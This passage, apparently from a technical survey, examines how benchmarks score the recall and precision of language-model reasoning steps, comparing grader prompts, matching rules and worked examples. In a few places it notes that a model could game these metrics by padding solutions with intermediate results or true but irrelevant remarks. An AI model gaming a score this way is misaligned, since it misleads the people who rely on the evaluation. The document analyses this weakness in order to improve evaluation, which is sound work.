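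The usual reason to split is that a checker can miss a false part when other parts are true. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a claim with three assertions, two supported by the evidence and one contradicted by it. A checker that reads the whole claim at once may accept it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its own system repeatedly made this kind of error.

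Splitting doesn't reliably make a checker more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into atomic facts, typically two to four each. GPT-4's performance barely changed, smaller specialised checkers gave mixed results, and the cost rose two to four times. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each sub-claim came with its own evidence, but adding noisy sub-claims without evidence lowered F1 by 0.07 on another. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting a claim into sub-questions made verification worse, mainly because some questions drew the model away from the main point to side issues.

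Splitting can also remove context. A claim such as "he won it twice" is impossible to check alone, but when *DnDScore* (2024) restored the context of such claims, they became less atomic and repeated more of each other's content. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) concludes that neither very small nor very large units are ideal. Its fixed frame with six slots can break short claims into pieces too vague to check, and using a variable number of facts avoids this. The study keeps the frame because its error classification depends on it, but doesn't claim that the frame is the most accurate way to split. *TriQua* (2026) gives the splitter the question and surrounding context but tells it not to turn them into claims.

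*Core* (2024) showed that obvious or repetitive claims can inflate a text's factual score, and introduced a filter that selects informative, non-repeating claims. When *DnDScore* applied this filter, FActScore changed by at most two percent for every method except one, whose score fell by almost four percent. This inflation may therefore be small for ordinary text and become serious mainly when a model learns to exploit the score.

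Only some of these findings have been tested on reasoning. *ProcessBench* found uneven step sizes in mathematical solutions, and the comparison with GPT-5 Mini measured how often a keyword splitter cuts too coarsely. The figures for lost context, trivial claims and checker accuracy come from factual text. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), which covers models trained to score individual steps, argues for better splitting because a badly placed cut can lead these models to penalise a valid partial step.

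Lost context probably matters at least as much in reasoning, since nobody can judge "so x = 9" without the equation before it. MME-CoT's premises and DAG-MATH's parents both supply that context. Long solutions also often repeat steps, and the benchmarks treat repetition differently. A solution with nine sound steps that then restates one of them gets 9/9 under MME-CoT's rules, which merge the repetition, and 9/10 under Sci-ρ's, which count it as padding.

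### Long solutions and backtracking

Models that reason at length can easily exceed a limit of 40 steps. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* reports that QwQ and Qwen3 solutions routinely reach 50 to 70 steps, and the 100 solutions in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* averaged about 112 paragraphs. A grader limited to 40 steps would have to combine nearly three of those paragraphs per step or leave some out. MME-CoT's instructions tell the grader to omit nothing and to stop at 40 steps. The only step they specifically require it to keep is the one with the final answer.

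Precision can differ greatly depending on whether the grader merges steps or drops them. Suppose a solution has 80 steps and eight are wrong, so its precision is 0.90. If the grader merges the steps in pairs and rejects any pair with an error, and each wrong step is in a different pair, precision is 32/40, or 0.80. If it instead drops 40 steps, including all eight wrong ones, precision is 1.00.

A fixed merging rule at least makes the effect predictable. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) limits solutions to 100 steps by merging neighbouring steps as evenly as possible. A solution with 140 steps becomes 60 single steps and 40 pairs, and no step is dropped. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* allows at most eight units and puts everything left over into the last one, which can be very long. The paper warns that the final measurement for such a solution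 is not comparable with that for a shorter one.

Backtracking is harder to handle because the model can retract an earlier sentence in a later one. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing metrics were not designed for this, and that a wrong step scores badly even if the model later corrects it. The splitter affects whether the grader can detect the error. Cutting at "wait" makes the error a separate step, but keeping the error and its correction together gives the grader one step that ends in the right conclusion.

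A splitter can also omit the correction. In the similar-triangles example, GPT-4o's list kept QVQ's conclusion that angle F must be a right angle but left out QVQ's next remark, that it might not be. The list was about half the permitted length, so the 40-step limit can't explain the omission.

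## How each reference step is looked for in the solution: recall

To calculate step recall, a grader looks for each reference step in the model's solution. Azmi and colleagues express the search as a function J(g), which is 1 if the solution covers reference step g and 0 if it doesn't. For a problem with m reference steps:

Recall = (J(g₁) + J(g₂) + … + J(gₘ)) ÷ m

The arithmetic is simple. The hard part is J, which depends on what the grader sees and what it accepts as a match.

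### One grading call

In Sci-ρ, GPT-5.4 receives the reference solution, the model's solution, the problem description and sometimes the figure. Its instructions are to count the reference steps first and then decide whether the model's solution covers each one. It must reply in machine-readable JSON with the number of steps, a "true" or "false" for each step, and a one-sentence reason for each verdict. If there are five reference steps and only the third is "false", recall is 4/5.

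This format has two weaknesses. The grader counts the reference steps itself, so a miscount changes the denominator unless software checks the count. The grader also gives its reasons after its verdicts, so they help a person audit the grading but can't improve the verdicts.

MME-CoT uses a similar call, which gives GPT-4o the problem, the correct answer, the solution and the reference steps, and asks it to judge all the reference steps in order.

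*MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate grader call for each reference step. The benchmark has 1,340 questions about images and videos, averaging 4.17 reference steps each, so grading one model on the full benchmark takes about 5,600 calls. In each call, the grader is given one reference step and a numbered list of the model's steps, and looks for the model step that fits best. Because the grader names that step, its verdict is easy to check. The grader, Qwen3-32B, reads only text, so when a reference step describes an image, the grader can only compare that description with the model's.

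Some solutions are too long for Qwen3-32B to read at once. Huang and colleagues divide these into groups of steps, grade each group separately and merge the results. If a match in any group counts, a long solution has more chances of a mistaken match. For example, a grader that wrongly accepted a step in 5% of groups would give false credit to about 19% of solutions with four groups, if its errors were independent.

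In EngTrace, Gull and colleagues calculate recall for each problem and then average over problems, so every problem counts equally. Suppose a model reaches one of two reference steps on a short problem and all ten on a long one. The mean of the two recalls is 0.75, but pooling the steps would give 11/12, or 0.92. A missed step therefore lowers the mean more when the problem has fewer reference steps.

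### What counts as a match

The three prompts define a match differently:

- **MME-CoT:** the solution must state the reference step or directly entail it, and every detail must match, including specific values.
- **Sci-ρ:** the solution must perform the same operation with equivalent reasoning. Other notation and variable names are fine, but wrong values and wrong operations are not.
- **MM-THEBench:** a "match" has the same meaning and purpose as the reference step and is correct. A "partial" match covers some of the meaning but leaves out key details or important intermediate results, or contains a minor error. Anything else is a "mismatch".

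To see how these rules differ, take an invented reference step from a circuit problem: "The current is 6 V ÷ 12 Ω = 0.5 A, flowing from A to B." A literal reading of each rule gives these verdicts:

| The solution has | MME-CoT | Sci-ρ | MM-THEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| V/R = 500 mA, from A to B | reached | reached | match |
| I = 6/12 = 0.5 A | not reached | reached | partial |
| I = 6/12 = 0.6 A, from A to B | not reached | not reached | partial |

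The second solution leaves out the direction of the current, so the step doesn't count as matched under MME-CoT's rule. It does under Sci-ρ's, because the operation and the value are both right. If the problem has five reference steps and the solution reaches the other four, its recall is 0.8 under MME-CoT's rule and 1.0 under Sci-ρ's. It would be 0.9 under MM-THEBench's if a partial match earned half a point.

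Huang and colleagues give half a point for a partially correct final answer, but they don't specify a weight for a partially matched step. A solution with two matches and two partial matches has a recall of 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0, depending on whether a partial match earns nothing, half a point or a full point.

Partial credit avoids all-or-nothing grading of a reference step that contains several details, such as the first step of MME-CoT's triangle problem. But it can reward the kind of error that step-level grading is supposed to catch, such as the 0.6 A in the third solution. It is better to make the reference steps atomic, with one detail in each. If the size and direction of the current were separate steps, the second solution would get credit for the size and the third for the direction, and the grader would only have to answer yes or no for each step.

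A grader may also be stricter or more lenient than its prompt requires. In MME-CoT's question about the two dishes, the reference describes the first dish as a fruit and nut salad, but Qwen2-VL-7B and QVQ-72B both called it yogurt with fruit. If the only step they missed was the one about chicken, GPT-4o accepted that description, despite the instruction that all details must match. But in the triangle problem, where Jiang and colleagues gave it the same instructions, it apparently rejected a similarity statement because of one wrong letter.

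### Scoring against the best-matched route

When a problem has several listed routes, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of steps reached on each and keep the highest. If Sᵏ is the list of reference steps for route k:

k₀ = the route k with the largest value of |Sᵏ matched| ÷ |Sᵏ|

Recall = |Sᵏ⁰ matched| ÷ |Sᵏ⁰|

They also report recall separately for inferences and image captions, using the same route k₀ for both.

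Suppose the problem is to find the minimum value of x² − 6x + 11. The reference might list two routes.

Route 1, by calculus:

1. The derivative is 2x − 6.
2. The derivative is zero at x = 3.
3. At x = 3, the expression is 9 − 18 + 11 = 2.
4. The minimum is 2.

Route 2, by completing the square:

1. The expression equals (x − 3)² + 2.
2. A square is never negative.
3. The minimum is 2.

A model writes "x² − 6x + 11 = (x − 3)² + 2, so the minimum is 2." This solution contains one of the four steps on route 1 and two of the three on route 2, so its recall is the higher of the two fractions, 2/3. If the benchmark listed only route 1, the same solution would score 1/4.

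Because a solution's recall is taken from its best route, an extra route can raise it but never lower it, so it is easier to score well on questions for which the annotators found more routes. Short routes also give more weight to the final answer. A model that writes only "2" gets 1/3 with both routes listed, but would get 1/4 if the calculus route were the only one.

A solution can't combine credit from different routes. Suppose a model differentiates, finds x = 3, then rewrites the expression as (x − 3)² + 2 and reads off the minimum. The solution is complete, but it includes only three of the four steps on one route and two of the three on the other, so its recall is 0.75, the higher of the two fractions.

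Sometimes the routes differ in only one step, so a full second list is unnecessary. In the reference for the question about the two dishes, one step joins two reasons with "or": the first dish is healthier because of the fruit and nuts, or because it has fewer calories and less fat. A solution that gives either reason earns credit for the step.

### Looking for values with software

EngTrace's reference steps are milestones, so software can do most of the matching. It searches the whole response for each milestone's value and accepts any number within 0.5%. It also accepts the value multiplied or divided by 60, 100, 1,000, 3,600, a million or a billion, to allow for unit changes such as minutes to seconds or metres to millimetres.

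Gull and colleagues tested the tolerance by matching each solution against its own milestones and then against those of other versions of the same problem, which have different numbers. With a good tolerance, a solution matches many of its own milestones and few of the others. The gap between the two match rates was 0.705 at a tolerance of 0.5%, 0.697 at 0.2%, and 0.568 at 2%.

The software passes any milestone it can't find to a language model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro. This grader sees the problem, the solution, and the name and correct value of each unmatched milestone, but not the rest of the reference solution. It gives one of three verdicts:

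- **Reached:** the solution obtains the quantity correctly, perhaps in other units, in an equivalent form or with different rounding.
- **Not needed:** the solution reaches a correct result by a valid route that doesn't pass through the quantity.
- **Missing:** the solution doesn't obtain the quantity, or gets it wrong.

Only a verdict of "reached" earns credit. The grader judges 11% to 24% of the milestones, depending on the model under test, and its verdicts raise a model's average recall by 0.019 to 0.045. Most of the score therefore comes from a fixed rule that gives the same result every time.

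Grading Qwen3-235B-2507's attempt at the gas viscosity problem took both stages. The problem has seven milestones, two of which belong to the unnecessary lookup of the collision integral. The software found one milestone, the molar mass multiplied by the temperature, although the solution's value of 62.8058 is exactly 1,000 times smaller than the reference value of 62,805.8. The grader ruled that the solution had reached two more milestones (the squared diameter of the molecule and the formula's denominator), didn't need the two lookup values, and was missing the numerator and the final viscosity. Recall was 3/7, or 0.43.

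The software appears to have given credit for the mistake that spoiled the solution, because it treated a factor of 1,000 as a change of unit. The formula's constant requires the molar mass in grams per mole, but the solution's product, 62.8058, was calculated in kilograms. The formula takes the square root of this product, so the numerator came out too small by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. The software doesn't recognise that factor as a unit change, and the grader marked the numerator as missing. Accepting a factor of 1,000 is harmless when a solution reports a length in millimetres, but not when the formula only works in one unit.

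### What value matching ignores

The software compares only values. It doesn't check the name or unit the solution gives a quantity, which step the value appears in, or whether the steps are in a sensible order. A value still counts if the solution later withdraws it.

A solution can therefore have perfect recall and still contain a false rule. Gull and colleagues changed one formula in a correct solution to a problem about water flowing in a channel. The hydraulic radius is the area divided by the wetted perimeter, A/P, but the altered step read "R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m". The formula is upside down, but the substituted numbers and the result are still correct, so every milestone matched.

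Values can also match by coincidence. To measure how often, Gull and colleagues matched solutions with wrong answers against the milestones of another version of the same problem. Between 10% and 18% of the milestones matched, depending on the model, compared with between 38% and 85% when the same solutions were matched against the milestones of their own version. Coincidence therefore doesn't explain most of the credit, but a recall of 0.15 on a wrong solution may be due entirely to coincidence.

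The final answer also accounts for part of the score. For about a fifth of EngTrace's problems, the only milestones are values in the final answer. Leaving out all answer milestones lowers the models' average recall by 0.05 to 0.08. Some of this fall comes from dropping the problems that have no other milestones, but counting the answer as a reference step should raise recall similarly on other benchmarks.

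### Comparing wording and values together

Another way to match steps without a language model as grader is to compare both their wording and their values. *FinChain*, a 2026 benchmark of financial problems by Xie, Orel and colleagues, does this with a metric called ChainEval, which multiplies the similarity of two sentences by the agreement of the values in them.

Suppose a reference step calculates one year's interest as 50 dollars, and a model step with nearly the same wording has a similarity of 0.9. If the model step's value is also 50, the product is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If its value is 60 and the agreement is zero, the product is zero, whereas ROSCOE's similarity scores would be high despite the wrong figure. An unrelated sentence that happens to contain the number 50 gets a low product because its similarity is low, whereas EngTrace's software would count it as a match.

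ChainEval then aligns the steps of the two solutions in order using dynamic time warping, a general method for pairing up two sequences. The scores for each pair of steps form a grid, with the reference steps down one side and the model steps along the other. The method finds the path through the grid that has the best total score and only moves forward. One step can pair with several consecutive steps in the other solution, so the alignment still works when a model spreads a reference step over three lines.

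Keeping the steps in order prevents a number in the opening restatement of the problem from matching a result near the end. But it also penalises harmless changes of order. In EngTrace's vorticity problem, the reference calculates the derivative 2.6 before the derivative −1.3, but a model could calculate −1.3 first. A path that only moves forward can't pair both derivatives correctly, so the model loses credit for one of them. EngTrace's search ignores order and would find all three values.

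Gull and colleagues also tried matching whole steps by numbers and meaning, and used a panel of language models for some of the unmatched steps. They chose milestone matching with a single grader because it agreed best with the experts' labels.

### Shortcuts and unlisted routes

The main objection to recall is that a model loses marks for taking a valid shortcut or a route that nobody listed.

MM-THEBench's results suggest that this happens. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the benchmark's reference steps, which people then checked and revised. On the image questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were about equally accurate (67.3% and 67.9%), but Gemini's step recall was 70.2% and GPT-5's was 59.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model in the same family, had the second-highest recall, at 62.8%. Huang and colleagues graded the visible step-by-step answers of all three models, so the gap doesn't come from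 comparing hidden reasoning with a written answer. The grader was a Qwen model, so it wasn't favouring its own family. Gemini may just explain its work more fully, but more likely the reference steps still reflect how it solves and divides up a problem. Huang and colleagues treat Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores mainly as a check on the annotation, not as evidence that it reasons better.

EngTrace shows a similar effect between a strong model and a weaker one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.988 for final answers and Qwen3-235B-2507 scored 0.899, but their recall was almost the same, at 0.899 and 0.892. When software alone did the matching, Qwen's recall was slightly higher. Qwen writes out about three times as many calculations per response, which probably offsets the effect of its mistakes on recall.

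One reply to the objection is to list more routes, as MME-CoT does, but two routes may not be enough even for a simple problem. For x² − 6x + 11, a model could also use the standard formula for the lowest point of a parabola to get x = 3, then substitute to get 2. It would reach only the last two steps of the calculus route, so its recall would be 0.5 even though its solution is complete.

Another option is to remove unnecessary steps from the denominator. When Gull and colleagues left out the milestones that their grader had ruled "not needed", DeepSeek's recall rose from 0.899 to 0.982 and Qwen's from 0.892 to 0.956, and the difference between the two models became statistically significant. On this measure, about four-fifths of DeepSeek's apparent shortfall from perfect recall was due to its choice of route. The fair figure probably lies between the original score and this one, because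 the grader wrongly excuses some milestones and marks some unnecessary ones as missing.

A benchmark could also list only the results that every valid route must reach. For x² − 6x + 11, the two listed routes share only the final answer, so measuring recall would add nothing to checking that answer. This approach works better for long problems with natural stages, where any solver has to find, say, the force on a beam before its deflection.

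Finally, the question could list the intermediate results to report. EngTrace's prompt asks for the equations, numbered steps and a clear substitution of values, but it doesn't name the milestones. Naming them would be fairer to a model that skips lines, but it would also give every model an outline of the solution.

None of these replies fully solves the problem. Recall is most useful for comparing solutions that take the same approach, or for finding where a wrong solution departs from that approach. If two models both get nearly all the answers right, a small difference in recall is weak evidence that one reasons better.

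### Writing everything out

A model may also be able to raise its recall just by writing more, especially with value matching, because the software will accept a matching number even if it appears in a long list of numbers.

In EngTrace, extra numbers have a tiny effect on the recall of ordinary solutions. Gull and colleagues compared responses to problems from the same template and found that ten additional numbers in a response were associated with an increase of only 0.002 in recall (95% interval 0.0005 to 0.0041). Across all problems, each model's recall fell slightly as its responses included more numbers, probably because long responses tend to come from problems with more steps.

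Huang and colleagues found something similar when they plotted recall against the length of the reasoning for five models. Solutions could reach high recall without being very long, and the highest recall declined once the reasoning became very long. They suggest that long reasoning can deviate from the correct path. But models also write more when a question is hard, so the plot can't show how writing more about the same question would affect recall.

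Gull and colleagues came closer to answering that by adding the governing equations to EngTrace's questions and testing three models. The final-answer scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini changed by less than 0.05, but both models stated more of the milestones. The equations may have improved their reasoning in ways the final-answer scores don't reflect. A simpler explanation is that a model given a formula writes down the quantities in it.

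These results describe models that weren't rewarded for padding their solutions, so they don't show what a model would do if its developers trained it to score well on recall. Combining recall with precision only partly guards against padding, because a model that writes out many correct and distinct intermediate results can raise its recall without lowering its precision.

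## How the model's own steps are scored for precision

To calculate step precision, a grader goes through the model's solution and decides whether each step is sound. Azmi and colleagues express this decision as a function J(s), which is 1 if model step s is valid and 0 if it isn't. For a solution with n graded steps:

Precision = (J(s₁) + J(s₂) + … + J(sₙ)) ÷ n

The formula looks like the one for recall, but the benchmark's makers don't control n. It depends on how much the model writes, how the splitter divides it, and which steps the grader leaves out of the count. The grader's decision is also harder because it has to judge whatever the model wrote, whereas in recall it looks for a statement it can assume is correct.

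### Steps that the reference doesn't list

A model step that is missing from the reference may be wrong, unnecessary, or correct and useful, so the grader can't simply reject it. For example, GPT-4o scored Qwen2-VL-7B's solution to the similar-triangles problem at 8/8, but at least four of the eight steps are algebra that the reference skips: substituting the lengths, simplifying 3/15 to 1/5, cross-multiplying, and writing DE = 45/5. If only matching steps counted, this faultless solution would score at most 4/8, and leaving out some of the algebra could raise its score.

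Li and colleagues' precision formula for THINK-Bench divides the number of model steps that match a reference step by the total number of model steps. Their grader prompt is more lenient, with four possible verdicts: "Match", "Reasonable" for a valid step that isn't in the reference, "Wrong", and "N/A" for background information. They don't explain how a "Reasonable" verdict affects the score, but their results suggest that it counts as correct. Qwen3-235B had a precision of 87%, yet it used an average of 4,969 tokens per question, about half of them after it first reached the right answer. It seems unlikely that 87% of the steps in such long solutions matched a list of about ten reference steps.

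Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VCR-Bench*, built a benchmark of 1,034 questions about videos, with about four reference steps per question and GPT-4o as the grader. Their formula has three classes of step:

Precision = correct steps ÷ (correct steps + incorrect steps)

The formula leaves out the third class, irrelevant steps. A step is irrelevant if the reference doesn't contain it, or if the grader can't tell from the reference whether it is correct. But the paper also defines an incorrect step as one that "does not match or contradicts" the reference, which would put many of the same steps in the denominator. The prompt has a different rule, under which an unlisted step counts as a match if it is valid and helpful, and a step that doesn't help is marked "Redundant". In one published example, the question is in which month a woman ran her second race. GPT-4o left the model's opening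 plan to watch the video carefully out of the count, accepted the other three steps, and gave the solution 3/3.

In MME-CoT, Jiang and colleagues count a step as sound if it matches the reference or passes four tests:

- Its premises don't contradict the reference or the correct answer.
- Its logic is valid.
- Its conclusion doesn't contradict the reference.
- Its conclusion supports the correct answer or is neutral towards it.

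Background information is not graded, and it can make up much of a solution. When Qwen2-VL-7B compared the two dishes, GPT-4o classed six of its twelve steps as background. Five of the six are claims about nutrition, for example that yogurt is a good source of protein and that fried foods are typically high in calories. These claims are reasonable, but a false one would not have lowered the precision score unless the grader rejected a later step that relied on it.

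Sci-ρ has no such exemption, so every numbered step stays in the denominator. A step is valid if it matches a reference step, is a correct part of one, or is a correct intermediate result that logically follows. It is invalid if it restates a completed step, uses a wrong formula, value or operation, or brings in reasoning with no basis in the problem.

The rule against restatement can lower the score of a correct solution, because models often finish by repeating their result. In one calculus problem, step 7 of GPT-5.4's solution calculates x = −0.80/2 = −0.40, and step 8 gives the x-coordinate as approximately −0.4. Under a literal reading of the rule, step 8 is padding, so this correct solution can score no more than 7/8.

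### One solution under four rules

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A 2 kg ball falls from rest at a height of 20 m. With g = 10 m/s² and no air resistance, how fast is it moving when it reaches the ground? The reference has four steps: the ball starts with 400 J of potential energy, it has 400 J of kinetic energy at the ground, v² = 400, and v = 20 m/s. A model writes ten steps:

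1. The potential energy is 2 × 10 × 20 = 400 J.
2. The kinetic energy at the ground is 400 J.
3. ½ × 2 × v² = 400, so v² = 400.
4. v = 20 m/s.
5. As a check, the fall takes √(2 × 20/10) = 2 s.
6. After 2 s the speed is 10 × 2 = 20 m/s, which agrees.
7. A heavier ball would land at the same speed.
8. The ball's momentum at the ground is 40 kg m/s.
9. Halfway down, the ball is moving at 10 m/s.
10. The ball reaches the ground at 20 m/s.

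Steps 1 to 4 match the reference. Steps 5 to 8 are correct but not in the reference. Step 9 is wrong because the speed halfway down is √200, or about 14 m/s. Step 10 repeats step 4.

| Rule | Sound steps | Graded steps | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINK-Bench's formula | 5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| VCR-Bench's formula | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| MME-CoT's prompt | 8 | 9 | 0.89 |
| Sci-ρ's prompt | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |

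THINK-Bench's formula accepts the repetition, because it matches a reference step, but treats the four correct extra steps like the false one. VCR-Bench's formula also accepts the repetition, but it drops every step that the reference doesn't contain, including the false one, so the solution gets a perfect score. MME-CoT's rule merges the repetition and rejects only step 9. Sci-ρ's rule rejects both step 9 and step 10.

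VCR-Bench's prompt would probably give a fifth result, a precision of 6/7, or 0.86. The grader would accept the two checking steps as helpful, set aside the remarks about heavier balls and momentum, merge the repetition and reject step 9. A precision of 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.75 on another is therefore weak evidence of which model makes more mistakes.

MME-CoT's rule is the most sensible of the four for measuring how reliable a solution is, because it penalizes little besides false statements. But it also depends more than the others on the grader's judgement.

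### What the reference can't settle

A reference helps less with precision than with recall. In the example above, the grader scores recall by comparing each of four known statements with the solution. Those statements don't help it judge steps 5 to 9, which it must do to score precision. To reject step 9, it has to work out the speed after a fall of 10 m, which is not in the reference.

The grader can use the reference to confirm the steps it lists. It can also catch an error when the solution gives a different value for a listed quantity, such as a potential energy of 40 J. How often the reference helps in these ways depends on how closely the solution follows it. If a model solves the whole problem by an unlisted route, its solution and the reference may share only the final answer, and the grader can then do little better than it could without reference steps.

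The correct answer is a weaker guide to whether a step is right. One of MME-CoT's tests is whether a step's conclusion supports the correct answer, but false steps can do that too. In the violin problem, the model's false argument about a falling amplitude supported the right answer, "down". Yeadon and colleagues found that giving graders the final answer didn't help them flag solutions like this one.

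The grader probably relies on written descriptions to judge claims about an image, because the precision prompt has places for the question, the solution, the answer and the annotations but doesn't mention an attached image. Jiang and colleagues' annotators checked and corrected 1,579 descriptions of image content, more than are used as reference steps, so the grader has some extra material for judging a model's description of an image. But no annotator can describe everything in a picture. In the question about puppies sticking out their tongues, GPT-4o's solution mentioned that one puppy was sitting on an orange blanket. The reference steps for that question cover only the puppies and their tongues, so the grader can't use them to confirm the blanket.

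### Errors that carry forward

A single slip can make many later steps false. Suppose a pump drains a 200-litre tank at 15 litres a minute for 8 minutes, then at 10 litres a minute until it is empty, and the question is how long this takes in total. A model writes:

1. The pump first removes 15 × 8 = 130 litres.
2. That leaves 200 − 130 = 70 litres.
3. At 10 litres a minute, the rest takes 7 minutes.
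4. The total is 8 + 7 = 15 minutes.

The only mistake is in step 1, where the product should be 120. Each later step is a correct deduction from a wrong number. Precision is therefore 0/4 if the grader checks whether each step is true, but 3/4 if it checks whether each step follows from the one before.

All four benchmarks are closer to the first reading. Under MME-CoT's and THINK-Bench's prompts, a step fails if its premises contradict the reference. VCR-Bench counts a step that contradicts the reference as incorrect, and under Sci-ρ's prompt a wrong value makes a step invalid. As a result, the score depends on where the mistake occurs. If the model had made its only mistake in step 4, adding 8 and 8 to get 15, its precision would have been 3/4 under either reading.

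The better reading depends on the purpose of the score. Someone who wants to rely on the intermediate results needs to know that all four numbers are wrong, but a score meant to show how often the model reasons badly should count one error, as a teacher does when giving follow-through marks. A single precision score can't do both. A benchmark could report both scores if it used a format such as DAG-MATH's, in which each step lists the earlier steps it uses, because software could then trace which errors begin at a step and which come from those earlier steps.

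GPT-4o didn't apply the rule about premises consistently in MME-CoT's published examples. When GPT-4o graded Qwen2-VL-7B's comparison of the two dishes, it rejected only one of the six graded steps, most likely the description of the second dish as fried food. If so, it accepted the next inference, that the dish doesn't look like a healthy choice, even though this inference relies on the description. As the premise for this inference, GPT-4o wrote only that fried foods in general are high in calories, fat and sodium. This doesn't contradict the reference, because it leaves out the mistaken description of the dish.

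In QVQ-72B's solution to the triangle problem, four of the graded inferences call the small triangle ADE. That wrong name is probably why GPT-4o didn't credit the solution with one of the reference steps when scoring recall. When scoring precision, GPT-4o rejected only one step in the solution, so it accepted at least three of the four inferences. It apparently treated the mislabelling as a serious error for recall but as harmless for precision.

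### Corrections, checks and dead ends

None of the four prompts has a rule for an error that the model later corrects. If the prompts are taken literally, the wrong step fails and the correction passes. In the tank problem, a model might write 15 × 8 = 130, correct it to 120, and then correctly find 80 litres, 8 minutes and a total of 16 minutes. Four of its five steps are sound, so its precision is 0.80. A model that never made the mistake would get 1.00, and one that never corrected it would get 0. Precision therefore rewards self-correction mainly because the correction prevents later errors.

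An error that the model later corrects arguably shouldn't count at all when the text is exploratory reasoning. Several of the flawed physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues examined contained a corrected error, which would not have misled a reader who finished the solution. Counting a corrected error is more reasonable in a final answer written for a user, since the model could have left it out. A benchmark that grades both kinds of text by the same rule will tend to penalise models that show their exploratory work.

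The rule that discourages repetition may also discourage verification. In one THINK-Bench question, three pencils and an eraser cost $1.24, five pencils and an eraser cost $1.82, and the task is to find the price of a pencil. DeepSeek-R1 subtracted one equation from the other and got 29 cents. It then checked this by calculating that the eraser costs 37 cents and confirming that five pencils and an eraser cost $1.82. After that, it repeated the subtraction and got 29 cents again. Only 278 of its 819 tokens came before the first correct answer.

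Suppose the reference lists four steps (the two equations, the difference of 58 cents, and the price of 29 cents), and a splitter divides the solution into those four plus two steps of checking and two of repetition. THINK-Bench's formula gives 6/8 because it accepts the repetition but not the checking. Sci-ρ's rule also gives 6/8, but because it accepts the checking and not the repetition. MME-CoT's rule merges the repetition and gives 6/6. Sci-ρ's rule is the most useful here if the aim is to encourage checking without rewarding padding, whereas THINK-Bench's formula would reward padding and discourage checking.

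Some steps make no claim that could be false. QVQ's list for the triangle problem includes "let DE = x" and "perhaps I need to find another way", both labelled as logical inferences. GPT-4o rejected only one of the 19 graded steps, so it accepted at least one of these two as sound, which raised QVQ's precision slightly. A model that often announces its plans could gain more in this way.

Solvers sometimes assume a statement to refute it. A proof by contradiction might assume that √2 is a fraction, and a solver might assume that option B is correct to rule it out. Applied literally, MME-CoT's first test would fail every step that depends on such an assumption, because the assumption contradicts the correct answer, and this would lower the precision score. A capable grader would probably recognise the technique, but the prompt doesn't include an exception for it.

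Jiang and colleagues score backtracking separately. GPT-4o finds the points where a model reconsiders, often marked by "Wait" or "Alternatively", and judges whether each reflection is valid. A valid reflection correctly identifies an earlier mistake or confirms an earlier conclusion with a new insight. The share of reflections that are valid is called reflection quality. QVQ scored 61.7% and Virgo-72B, another open model trained to reflect, scored 60.6%.

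In 200 of QVQ's solutions, Jiang and colleagues found four kinds of failure. The most common was ineffective reflection, in which the model reconsiders a wrong conclusion and replaces it with another wrong one. In the other three, the model proposes a new approach without carrying it out, repeats itself, or abandons a correct conclusion. These failures affect precision differently. Replacing one wrong conclusion with another adds a wrong step, but an approach that the model only proposes may count as sound, and a repetition may disappear when the grader merges steps.

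THINK-Bench uses nearly the same measure, and its scores range from 61.9% for a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to 92.2% for Qwen3-235B. Reflection quality shows better than precision whether second thoughts help, but it isn't suitable for ranking all models together because MME-CoT scores any model that doesn't reflect at 100.

### True but irrelevant remarks

A model can raise its precision under MME-CoT's rule by adding true but irrelevant remarks. A solution with four sound steps and one wrong step has a precision of 0.80. Adding five such remarks raises it to 0.90, although the reasoning is no better. Under VCR-Bench's prompt, the grader should class the remarks as redundant, which leaves precision at 0.80. Under THINK-Bench's formula, the remarks lower precision to 0.40.

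Leaving irrelevant remarks out of the count seems fairest, since they neither help nor hurt. But the grader then has to judge relevance as well as truth, and a false remark may go uncounted if the grader dismisses it as irrelevant.

Jiang and colleagues keep true remarks in precision and measure relevance separately. GPT-4o marks a step as relevant if at least 75% of its content relates to solving the problem. Correctness doesn't matter, so a false step is relevant if it is an attempt at a solution. Repeating an earlier relevant step also counts as relevant. A description of the image counts only if it contributes to the answer, supports a later conclusion, or helps to identify a pattern. If r is the share of relevant steps, the published score is:

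Relevance rate = (r − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8)

The rescaling is meant to amplify differences between models. It turns an r of 0.8 into 0 and leaves an r of 1 unchanged. In the puppy question, Qwen2-VL-7B had six relevant steps out of six, QVQ nine out of eleven, and GPT-4o six out of eight. Their rescaled scores are 1.00, 0.09 and −0.25, respectively. GPT-4o's two irrelevant steps were presumably its descriptions of an orange blanket and a purple background.

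The published averages therefore make models seem to digress more than they do. GPT-4o's relevance rate of 92.0% means that about 98.4% of its steps were relevant, and QVQ's 83.7% means that about 96.7% were. Most of the irrelevant steps describe the image. QVQ's relevance rate was 95.1% for inferences but only 63.9% for image observations.

Relevance and precision miss pointless repetition, because a repeated step is relevant and, if the grader doesn't merge it, also sound. They also miss some wasted work. For example, QVQ's calculation of AC in the triangle problem should pass both tests because it is true and was an attempt to solve the problem, although the solution never needed the result.

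### Judging each step only from what came before

In the four benchmarks, the grader receives the whole solution before it judges any step, so it may excuse a weak early step because the solution ends well. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) calls this hindsight bias and proposes causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE) to avoid it. To judge step 5, for example, the CaSE grader receives only the question and steps 1 to 4 as context, with no reference steps.

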